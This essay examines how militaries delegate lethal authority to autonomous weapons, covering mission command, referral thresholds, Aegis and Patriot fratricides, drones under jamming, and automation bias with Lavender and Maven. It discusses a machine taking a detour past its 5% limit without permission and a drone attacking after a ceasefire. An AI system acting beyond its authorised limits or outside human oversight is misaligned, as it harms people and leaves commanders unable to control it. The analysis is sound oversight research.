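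Devitt gives the example of an uncrewed vessel that comes across a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard. The vessel could help, but doing so might reveal its position. If its directive doesn't mention shipwrecks, it will presumably sail past, and the commander may have to answer for that too. A vessel that could refer such decisions to a commander would need a much shorter directive.

### Command instead of control

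Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same title for a broader model. They object to "meaningful human control", the term many governments prefer, because they take it to require a person who directly oversees the machine and can step in. Such oversight is difficult when the enemy is jamming the radio, and it gives up much of the machine's speed. They propose that the commander explain the mission's purpose and set its bounds, as in mission command, and let the machine work out how to achieve that purpose.

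A fictional medical evacuation illustrates the model. A soldier is badly wounded, and sending a helicopter is too dangerous. The commander decides to send the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered track, gives concealment priority over speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

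Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. This adds 2–3%, and the vehicle only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks the commander for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. Partway round, the commander receives the message and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and the vehicle is hard to fault for driving round a tree with a dying soldier on board. But it had reached its 5% limit, asked for permission, received no answer and gone ahead because the commander's wider purpose mattered more than the limit. A weapon that treated its target list the same way would attack without permission if a message were lost.

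Mission command leaves questions of method, such as the choice of a route, to the subordinate. Whom to shoot is a question of authority, which officers normally can't settle by appealing to the purpose of the mission. Hepworth and colleagues say that their model applies to all military AI, including weapons, but their example doesn't include an attack. A model for weapons would have to specify which limits a machine may stretch when nobody answers.

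They also argue that machines are better suited to mission command than Robert Bunker judged in an earlier assessment. Bunker gave a mixed verdict on whether machines could act on a commander's intent or use disciplined initiative, but they answer yes to both. They rely partly on the story of the casualty, which can show that the idea is coherent but not that a real vehicle would manage it. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust doesn't apply, since a machine can't trust anyone.

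They expect robots to have the equivalent of a rank, to show what each robot is suited to do and how much initiative it may take. This would make robots much easier to compare with officers. A vehicle with a lieutenant's rank could then refer upward whatever a lieutenant has to refer.

### What a question costs

Asking takes time, and sometimes the target leaves before the answer comes. Suppose an armed drone takes the captain's place in the clinic example and is watching four men eat lunch beside a dismantled mortar. Using invented numbers in arbitrary units, let the harm from a wrong strike, which might kill patients or an informer, be 50, and the harm from letting the mortar team get away be 3.

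If the drone fires without asking, it has a 10% chance of making a wrong strike, so the expected loss is 5. If it asks, headquarters can check what else it knows about the yard, which cuts the chance of a wrong strike to 2%, but there is a 40% chance that the men leave before the answer arrives. The chance that they leave adds 1.2 to the expected loss and the chance of a wrong strike adds 1, for a total of 2.2.

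Now suppose what appears to be a missile is flying towards a ship. There is a 1% chance that it is harmless, and shooting it down by mistake would again mean a loss of 50. If the ship's gun waits for permission, there is a 90% chance that the missile hits first, which would mean a loss of 100.

| | Fire without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar team at lunch | 10% × 50 = 5 | 40% × 3 + 2% × 50 = 2.2 |
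| Incoming missile | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | 90% × 100 = 90 |

It is better for the drone to ask before firing on the mortar team, and for the ship's gun to fire on the missile without asking. If nobody answers, the same numbers suggest that the drone should hold its fire and the ship's gun should shoot. For the drone, leaving the mortar team alone carries a loss of 3, compared with 5 for firing without approval.

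The mortar result depends on how often the drone would be wrong. If its chance of error fell below 4.4%, firing without asking would be better than asking. This supports the view that machines will gain authority as they improve, at least for some decisions. But a better camera would not prevent errors that come from facts the drone cannot observe, such as one of the four men being an informer.

The result also depends on how bad each outcome would be, which people have to decide. For the pickup truck across the border, the drone's aim hardly matters. If a strike there had a 1% chance of starting a war, and people rated the harm of that war at 10,000, the expected harm would be 100 even if every missile hit the right truck. Staff officers could do this arithmetic before a mission and give the drone only the resulting rules, so the people accountable for the ratings would be the ones who chose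 them.

The time a machine spends waiting for a human's answer will matter more as the other steps get faster. The Joint Staff's revised targeting manual predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If a drone needs ten seconds to find and hit a target, a two-minute wait for a colonel's answer takes up more than 90 percent of the total time.

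### Cases the machine doesn't recognise

The arithmetic assumes the drone has a good estimate of its own chance of error. Suppose the true chance in the clinic yard is 10%, but the software estimates it at 1%. The drone would then calculate an expected loss of 0.5 for firing and 2.2 for asking, so it would fire.

A machine can refer a decision upward only if it recognises that the case lies outside its limits. This is the main weakness of any such machine, because recognition is least reliable in unfamiliar cases. A program that sorts images into tanks, trucks and tractors may have no label for an object it has never encountered, so it picks the closest one, sometimes with great confidence. The case then passes the confidence check, and the program does not refer it to anyone.

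Devitt describes a ground vehicle whose sensor reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is in front of it. The figure measures how well the image fits what the software learned in training. A commander can rely on it in ordinary light with ordinary trucks. But the figure may still be 95% if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool the sensor, or if fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. A lieutenant could be fooled too, but might become suspicious if none of the trucks had moved all day.

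It is very difficult to know in advance when a system will be untrustworthy, and Devitt notes that some researchers think it may be impossible to get AI to detect this for itself. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists decoys, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure. But a referral procedure that depends on recognising such situations will miss some of them.

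Extra sensors help if they fail in different ways. A cardboard truck that fools a camera may not fool a heat sensor. But Devitt warns that a creative enemy could plant false signs for several sensors at once.

Raising the confidence threshold from 95% to 99% is of limited help, because a good decoy may also score 99%. It also sends officers more requests. If 300 vehicles each sent five requests a night, and an officer spent two minutes on each request, the army would need 50 hours of officers' time a night.

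Limits on area and time are more dependable because they need only a position and a clock. The enemy can falsify a satellite navigation signal, but a vehicle that stays at the bridge does not need one. If the army has closed the road and civilians have no reason to come within 600 metres at night, a mistaken identification is much less likely to kill a civilian. Phalanx works in roughly this way, with very little ability to identify what it is shooting at.

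### Rules too vague to check

Some limits are hard to check even if the machine recognises everything correctly. Software can compare a distance with 600 metres, but it can't test for "excessive" civilian harm or "hostile intent" until somebody defines them in measurable terms. Officers can argue about what a superior meant, and ask, but somebody has to settle the meaning for a machine beforehand, and that may be an engineer who has never met the commander.

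A brigade might send a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The drones can recognise tanks, but they may have no way to tell which ones belonged to the formation the commander chose. Just Security's analysis suggests that hunting them one by one would arguably break the link with the commander's original judgement. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible.

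The staff could replace "that formation" with "any tank within three kilometres of where the scouts saw it, for the next 40 minutes". The drones could check this, but it isn't quite what the commander approved. It would exclude one of the formation's tanks if it had driven four kilometres away, and include another unit's tank even if it was trying to surrender. If the radio still works, the swarm could instead send back pictures of the scattered tanks and let the commander choose again.

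## When there is no time or no link to ask

An army that could always count on its radio links would have much less use for autonomous weapons, because it could buy remote-controlled ones and have soldiers in a bunker make every decision. Autonomy is most useful when the enemy is jamming the link, or when a missile will arrive before anyone can answer a message. A weapon that has to ask permission is useless in both situations, so armies have a strong reason to let it act without asking. This is the strongest objection to the forecast that machines will have to ask higher command as officers do.

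The alternative is for someone to decide before the mission what the machine may attack when it can't reach anybody. The machine then has no decision to refer upward. The forecast is that machines will have no more authority than officers and will refer the same decisions upward. The objection mainly applies to the second claim. It would also apply to the first if armies gave machines advance permissions that they wouldn't give to people.

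American planners expect to fight without reliable links. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, argues in the War on the Rocks article *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this makes such weapons increasingly critical for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) interprets current policy as requiring a weapon to destroy itself or return to base if it needs new instructions and can't get them. Deveraux considers this an extra burden on the units that would rely most on autonomous weapons.

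### Half a minute at sea

An anti-ship missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. If it flies just above the waves, the curve of the Earth hides it from a warship's radar until it is about 30 kilometres away. The crew then has roughly half a minute to detect it, identify it and shoot it down, which is why the calculation for an incoming missile weighed so strongly against asking first.

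American cruisers and destroyers defend themselves with Aegis, a system that links a powerful radar to computers and missile launchers. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains the ships, says Aegis compresses the steps from detection to engagement into seconds. Crews can let the system carry out all these steps. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, explains that crews control the system through "doctrine statements". These are if-then rules that sort whatever the radar picks up by its position, course, speed, height and reply to an electronic identification signal. A rule might tell the system to engage anything that approaches fast and low without a friendly reply.

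Crews write these rules before a deployment, using intelligence about the threats they are likely to meet, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. In writing the rules, the crew delegates authority in advance, deciding at a calm moment what the system may do in the half minute when nobody has time to think.

The Navy doesn't normally use all of that freedom. A person has to approve each engagement, and a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers. Operators told Montgomery that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the ship's commanding officer. An old Navy training slide, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, allows automatic tracking and engagement "at command discretion".

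Under the American standing rules, a ship's captain may shoot at an incoming missile without consulting anyone. A captain who permits automatic firing delegates this power to the ship's computers. Neither the captain nor the computers need a link to headquarters, and the shortage of time gives the computers no more authority than the captain has. This holds for most air defence, because officers already make most decisions alone when there is no time to ask.

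Montgomery thinks the Navy has been too cautious. The paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer, USS Nitze, near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to wait for permission, as is normal in peacetime. When the alarm sounds, they have less than five seconds left, and the missiles hit. But the operators Montgomery interviewed were cautious because they didn't fully understand how the doctrine statements interacted, and they knew that rough weather and nearby coastlines can make a radar detect objects that don't exist or miss ones that do.

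Human approval has its own failures. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, and nearly hit a second. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy's inquiry blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier's group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The published summary doesn't state which firing mode the ship was using, so the incident is weak evidence for or against automation.

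### Patriot's two modes

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, does a similar job on land. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Once someone gave approval, Safeguard's computers mostly ran the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the risks of holding back were enormous and there would be little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot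 in 1984, it instructed crews not to use it.

Iraq's Scud missiles changed this in 1991. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each one, so crews switched to automatic. Patriot seemed to do well, though critics later disputed how well. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but it hit none. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on it, with little effect.

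The Army had therefore extended Patriot's authority based on its results against one kind of target, but Patriot also had to identify which objects were targets of that kind.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They did, killing both men on board the Tornado.

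The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered models from all over the world and not only those that Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters and had to relay messages by radio through another battery. With a better picture of the airspace, the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado.

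The inquiry found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. They had the authority to fire without asking, as a lieutenant under mortar attack would. The software mislabelled the Tornado, but the crew made the decision to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's change of course would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

Commanders then tried to add a check by keeping Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but putting the launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until somebody made them ready. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

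There was no ballistic missile to hit. As the interceptor approached the place where one should have been, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The F/A-18 case is harder to fit into the forecast than the Tornado case. The tactical director wanted to keep the decision to fire and believed that the order had done so. But automatic mode already gave the system authority to fire once the launchers were ready, and the officer had forgotten or never known that it was set that way.

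The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none of the missiles caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units operating, there may have been millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate could produce a few deaths.

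*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that war, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Hawley attributes this partly to a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

### Taking the authority back

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its controlling authority. Hawley points out that getting permission was often impractical against ballistic missiles, because they arrive too quickly, and that the restriction in effect removed Patriot from combat. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

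This is nearly the opposite of what the objection predicts. The Air Force required asking even though it was often too slow to be useful. That requirement took away all authority from both the crews and the computers, including the right of self-defence that American commanders normally always have.

The restriction did little harm, however, because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. An air force facing dozens of missiles a night would lose airfields under the same rule, and would probably choose differently. Even Hawley accepts that defence against a very large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because people would be overwhelmed.

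The Defense Science Board took a middle course, recommending more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. Hawley is less hopeful about supervision, because people are bad at watching an uneventful screen for hours and then taking over within seconds. He calls an automated weapon with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to.

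### When the drone loses its pilot

Air defence crews lack time to ask, but for drone pilots in Ukraine the problem is more often a lost link. Many attack drones on both sides are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by video, and jammers around the target tend to cut the signal in the last stretch of the flight. One remedy is a small computer on the drone that takes over the steering. If the pilot has marked a truck on the screen, for example, the drone keeps flying towards it after the video freezes.

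In this arrangement the pilot has decided what to hit and when. The software steers and tracks the truck as the picture changes. It can mistake the car behind for the truck and hit that instead. But it isn't choosing among targets, so the Pentagon would call the weapon semi-autonomous. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb worked similarly.

When the link fails, the pilot can no longer withdraw permission to strike. Suppose the truck turns and shows a red cross on its side. A pilot with a working link would break off the attack, but a drone that checks only whether it is still following the same truck will hit it. This doesn't give the drone extra authority. Artillery crews have always had the same limitation, since they can't call back a shell.

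Other drones choose their own targets after losing the link. Russia's V2U reportedly does this, as did the drones in the July 2026 attack on Zaporizhzhia that Moffett described. Whoever launched the Zaporizhzhia drones chose the city and the time, but the drones chose their routes and the fuel canisters they targeted.

Those drones needed no permission for each target, so they faced fewer checks than a pilot who had to call a headquarters. But it is much less clear that Russian pilots have to call one before attacking a petrol station. If they may choose such targets themselves, the drones had no more authority than the pilots, and the worry is how much authority the pilots have. Armies at war rarely publish such rules, and examining a wrecked drone doesn't reveal them.

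The war has also weakened the assumption that an army facing jamming must use autonomous drones or none at all. Both sides now fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps a pilot in control to the end of the flight. Horowitz is right that electronic warfare has made AI-guided weapons more necessary, but an army that wanted a human to approve each strike could often still find a way to arrange it.

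### Advance permission for nuclear weapons

Armed forces have faced the same problem with human commanders over the use of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, American leaders worried that a Soviet attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. If commanders needed permission and nobody could give it, they might be unable to use the weapons.

Declassified White House and Pentagon records show that President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 he authorised their use against aircraft attacking the United States, when defenders would have only minutes to respond. He signed a broader authorisation in 1957. In 1959 the Pentagon sent instructions allowing a small number of its most senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if the United States or its major forces abroad came under attack and there was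 clearly no time to get a decision from the president.

Within days of President Kennedy taking office in January 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him about these instructions. Bundy wrote that a commander who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The instructions stayed in place, and President Johnson renewed them in 1964.

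According to records from October 1968, President Johnson's advisers told him that existing instructions required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack came and the president was dead or missing. This applied even if the attack was conventional or an accident. Johnson approved new instructions that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

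So for part of the Cold War, some officers did not have to ask before the gravest decisions, because there might be no time or no link to ask. People now give the same reason for autonomous weapons. This exception weakens the argument that a machine would have to ask because an officer would. The history also shows how advance permission goes wrong. Staff officers wrote orders for the war they had in mind, and for years those orders also covered wars in which almost nobody would have wanted to carry them out.

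The permission went only to a few generals and admirals, not to captains, and applied only if they couldn't get an answer in time. The commanders could use their judgement about whether an attack was really happening. No president is known to have given a similar permission to a machine. Safeguard came closest, because its interceptors carried nuclear warheads and its computers ran most of the battle, but a person had to release the interceptors first, and they could only hit things in the sky. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, which Horowitz quotes, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

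### Part of the commander's authority

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by Horowitz, Deveraux and Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, answers the objection in much the same way. A person with authority decides to attack, picks the weapon and sets its limits. The weapon carries out that decision, so it can have only part of that person's authority.

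Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile in a battle where communications are down. A commander has authorised the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. It switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and steers into it. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz thinks the launch involves the same accountable human decision as launching an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that American pilots already use, and that the only difference is the smarter seeker.

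A harder case is a pilotless aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers. It would fire several missiles at several targets during a mission, without a pilot approving each shot. Horowitz says the commander who authorised the mission would still be responsible for the force the aircraft used.

The rule behind these examples, as Work's principles state it, is that only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone. Once they have, the weapon may complete the sequence without further oversight, within the legal, operational, geographical and time limits they have set. To show why anything stricter would be impractical, Work describes a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each finds its own target within seconds. Having people approve every hit would take 40 operators, each watching one warhead.

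Deveraux is more interested in who gives permission. The directive on autonomous weapons explains how to get one built and approved but gives commanders little guidance on when they may launch it. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to write that guidance, as it does for long-range missiles and artillery-delivered mines. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions controlled less controversial ones. Leaving every launch to the secretary or a four-star commander would be easy, but it would turn a battlefield tool into a strategic weapon that hardly anyone could use.

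A commander's staff would then work through a checklist covering where the weapon may fly and attack, which targets it may hit in each phase of the operation, and how long it may operate without human contact. Operators would need special training, and every unintended attack would lead to an investigation.

Under such a system, people still refer decisions to higher command, but they do it before launch. If a brigade commander wants drones to hunt for rocket launchers 80 kilometres behind the front, and the rules reserve attacks at that distance for the division, the commander, not the drones, has to ask the division. Likewise, the captain who wanted to shell the pickup truck across the border couldn't get round the rules by sending a drone with a broken radio.

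This seems to be the right answer to the objection. A machine will still have no more authority than the person who sends it, but we have to give up much of the claim that the machine itself will have to ask for permission, at least for weapons that fight without links, because their settings will already include that permission.

### Longer searches and looser descriptions

The answer is most convincing when a weapon strikes soon after launch, at something the commander has good reason to think is there. It gets weaker as the mission gets longer. For example, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, was designed to be fired towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon. If the ship wasn't where the crew expected, the missile would search the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch.

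During a weapon's 15-minute flight, a ship sailing at 30 knots can move up to about 14 kilometres in any direction, which leaves some 600 square kilometres to search. In an hour the ship can move about 56 kilometres, and the search area grows to nearly 10,000 square kilometres. The area increases with the square of the flight time. The commander may have known that there were no fishing boats near the warship, but it's much less likely that anyone checked the whole search area for them.

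The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of vehicles a weapon passes. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. If it passes ten on the way, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1%. If it spends the day over a busy road and passes 1,000, the chance is about 63%. The software is equally good in both cases, and the written permission may look the same, but the commander has accepted a much higher risk in the second.

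The Pentagon has turned down a weapon because its operators couldn't easily intervene after launch. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small flying munition that could travel up to 70 miles and search about 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to Work, the department never fielded it because leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link would have let operators step in, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

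Lack of time alone doesn't decide whether a weapon may attack without asking. Israel's Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, according to CSIS, but it attacks only sources of radar signals that match its library of enemy radars. The American CAPTOR mine, from 1979, sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low. There were no civilians at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

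Looser descriptions of the target cause more trouble. Deveraux suggests that future weapons could look for command posts by searching for tents that give off a lot of radio signals, but a field hospital also has tents and radios. An officer who saw the tents would look for ambulances and markings, and would probably call someone before attacking. Deveraux mentions possible limits, such as a ban on attacking people or wheeled vehicles, but warns that strict limits would make the weapons less useful. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission for now, because it would meet so many different situations.

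If an order is broad enough, the commander who gives it is no longer authorising an attack. An order to sink the warship at a certain position is a decision about that ship. An order to destroy any command post in a province over the next month is closer to a law, which the machine then applies to cases the commander never considered. Work's standard requires an attack to be "tied directly to a deliberate human decision". None of the three writers gives a test for when that connection is too weak.

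People also receive broad orders. A general may tell a captain to clear a province of command posts within a month, but the captain reports every day and needs permission for the difficult strikes. If an army gives the same order to a machine with no radio link, the army must either exclude those strikes or approve them all in advance. Approving them all would give the machine more authority than the captain had, though no more than the general had.

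### A permission that outlives the commander's own

None of these cases clearly shows a machine with more authority than the officer who deployed it. Aegis has had less authority than the ship's captain. The Patriot that hit the F/A-18 fired a shot its officer didn't intend, but that officer could have ordered it. The drones at Zaporizhzhia may have had as much authority as the officer who launched them, and nothing suggests they had more.

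The most plausible exception involves time. Suppose a commander launches a drone at 11:00 to search for tanks for six hours, and the enemy jams its link. At noon a ceasefire begins, and the commander loses the authority to attack anything except in self-defence. The permission the drone was carrying out has also ended, so it has no legal authority, but its settings have not changed. Until 17:00 it can still attack the enemy's tanks, which its commander would be punished for ordering.

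Mines have operated without further orders for more than a century, and they go on killing people long after the officers who laid them have retired. Soldiers can also keep following old orders. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant ordered to keep fighting on a Philippine island, refused to believe that the Second World War had ended and held out until 1974. He surrendered when the Japanese government found his former commander, by then a bookseller, and flew him out to cancel the order.

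## Harm that needs no extra authority

If armed forces did exactly what the argument predicts, no machine would get more authority than an officer in the same job, commanders would cancel old permissions when a ceasefire began, and every machine would refer to a superior any decision that an officer would have to refer. A drone would then never bomb a neighbouring country on its own initiative. But an officer could still approve whatever the software proposed, and an army could still give a lieutenant's permissions to as many machines as it could buy.

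### Twenty seconds for a name

Lavender, a program the Israeli army has reportedly used in Gaza, had no authority to attack anyone. It marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and officers decided whom to bomb. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

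Intelligence officers told Abraham that the army gave sweeping approval for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer, in a passage that Longreads republished, said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

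At that pace, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Half an hour on each name would take more than 2,300 shifts.

Abraham's sources put the program's error rate at about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would catch a mistake only if the target turned out to be a woman, so it would miss a police officer whose phone records resembled a fighter's, or a man who shared a fighter's name.

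The army also accepted more civilian deaths than in earlier wars. According to sources in the investigation, relayed by the Japanese news platform Nordot, an attack on a junior Hamas member could kill 15 or 20 civilians, and the army had authorised as many as 100 deaths to kill a commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In previous wars the limit had rarely reached ten.

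Raising such a limit gives officers more authority. Another program, Where's Daddy?, made high estimates of civilian harm more likely. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the program alerted the army when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families.

The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) also think that the early reports of officers having only seconds per target were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

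Both versions are a problem for the idea that limits on authority protect civilians, because Lavender had no authority in either one. If officers approved names with little checking, the program in effect decided who would die. If commanders chose to accept weak evidence, people did make the important decision, but they made it once for thousands of names.

### How readily people take a machine's advice

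People show automation bias when they rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy.

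Participants completed five practice rounds, in which they learned whether they had been right, and then ten real ones. They had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI program, which the experimenters described as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

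Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With advice from AI, the people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a little background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If that is right, a one-day course on AI might make officers defer to it more than no training would.

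These figures measure deference, not error, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is correct. The participants were also ordinary members of the public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original survey.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice against 9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and background in AI. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the experimenters had described the adviser as well tested.

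Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice from AI in 44.4% of these trials, about the same as the public. The figure probably overstates how much the cadets distrusted the program, because the number of trials is almost exactly what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the cadet's first answer was already right. That weakens the case for armies to worry more about officers who ignore good software.

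Military training seems to help, though a cadet who earns a few bonus points for a 12-minute survey is under much less pressure than an officer in a war. The experiment also made the task easier by having participants look at the aircraft and commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which armies could copy. An officer who receives a name and a recommendation has no first answer to defend. Showing officers the evidence before the program's verdict would take longer, but they would at least have formed a view.

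Better software may make this harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a program is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations has little reason to look closely at the next one.

### Minutes instead of hours

The US military has greatly sped up its targeting. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and picks out possible targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before that war, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

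Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He also promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. An officer who spends 20 seconds deciding whether to target someone is still making the final decision, so that promise could be kept even if officers approve targets with little scrutiny.

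American forces hit 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war, or about one every four minutes, day and night. Many officers shared the work, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

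David Deptula, a retired American general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Outsiders would need records to tell which had happened in a particular strike, and those records may not exist. When reporters asked the Pentagon about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, it replied that it could not determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

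Testing the software more thoroughly would only partly help. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the usual tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure in a military hierarchy. For example, these tests can measure how often a program mistakes a tractor for a tank, but not whether a tired major will notice the mistake.

### When headquarters looks at the same screen

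Referring a decision upward is supposed to get a second opinion from someone who knows more, but it works less well if that person is looking at the same software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven was in use "across the entire Department", according to ABC 17 News. A captain and a general may therefore both be looking at a building that the same program has labelled a command post.

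The drone over the clinic shows how much this matters. Asking was better than firing at once, with an expected loss of 2.2 against 5, because headquarters could check what else it knew. If headquarters has only the drone's own information, the chance of a wrong strike stays at 10%. The loss from asking is then 1.2 for the risk that the men leave plus 5 for the risk of a wrong strike, or 6.2. Asking has become worse than firing at once, because the delay buys nothing. (Leaving the men alone, with a loss of 3, would be better than either.)

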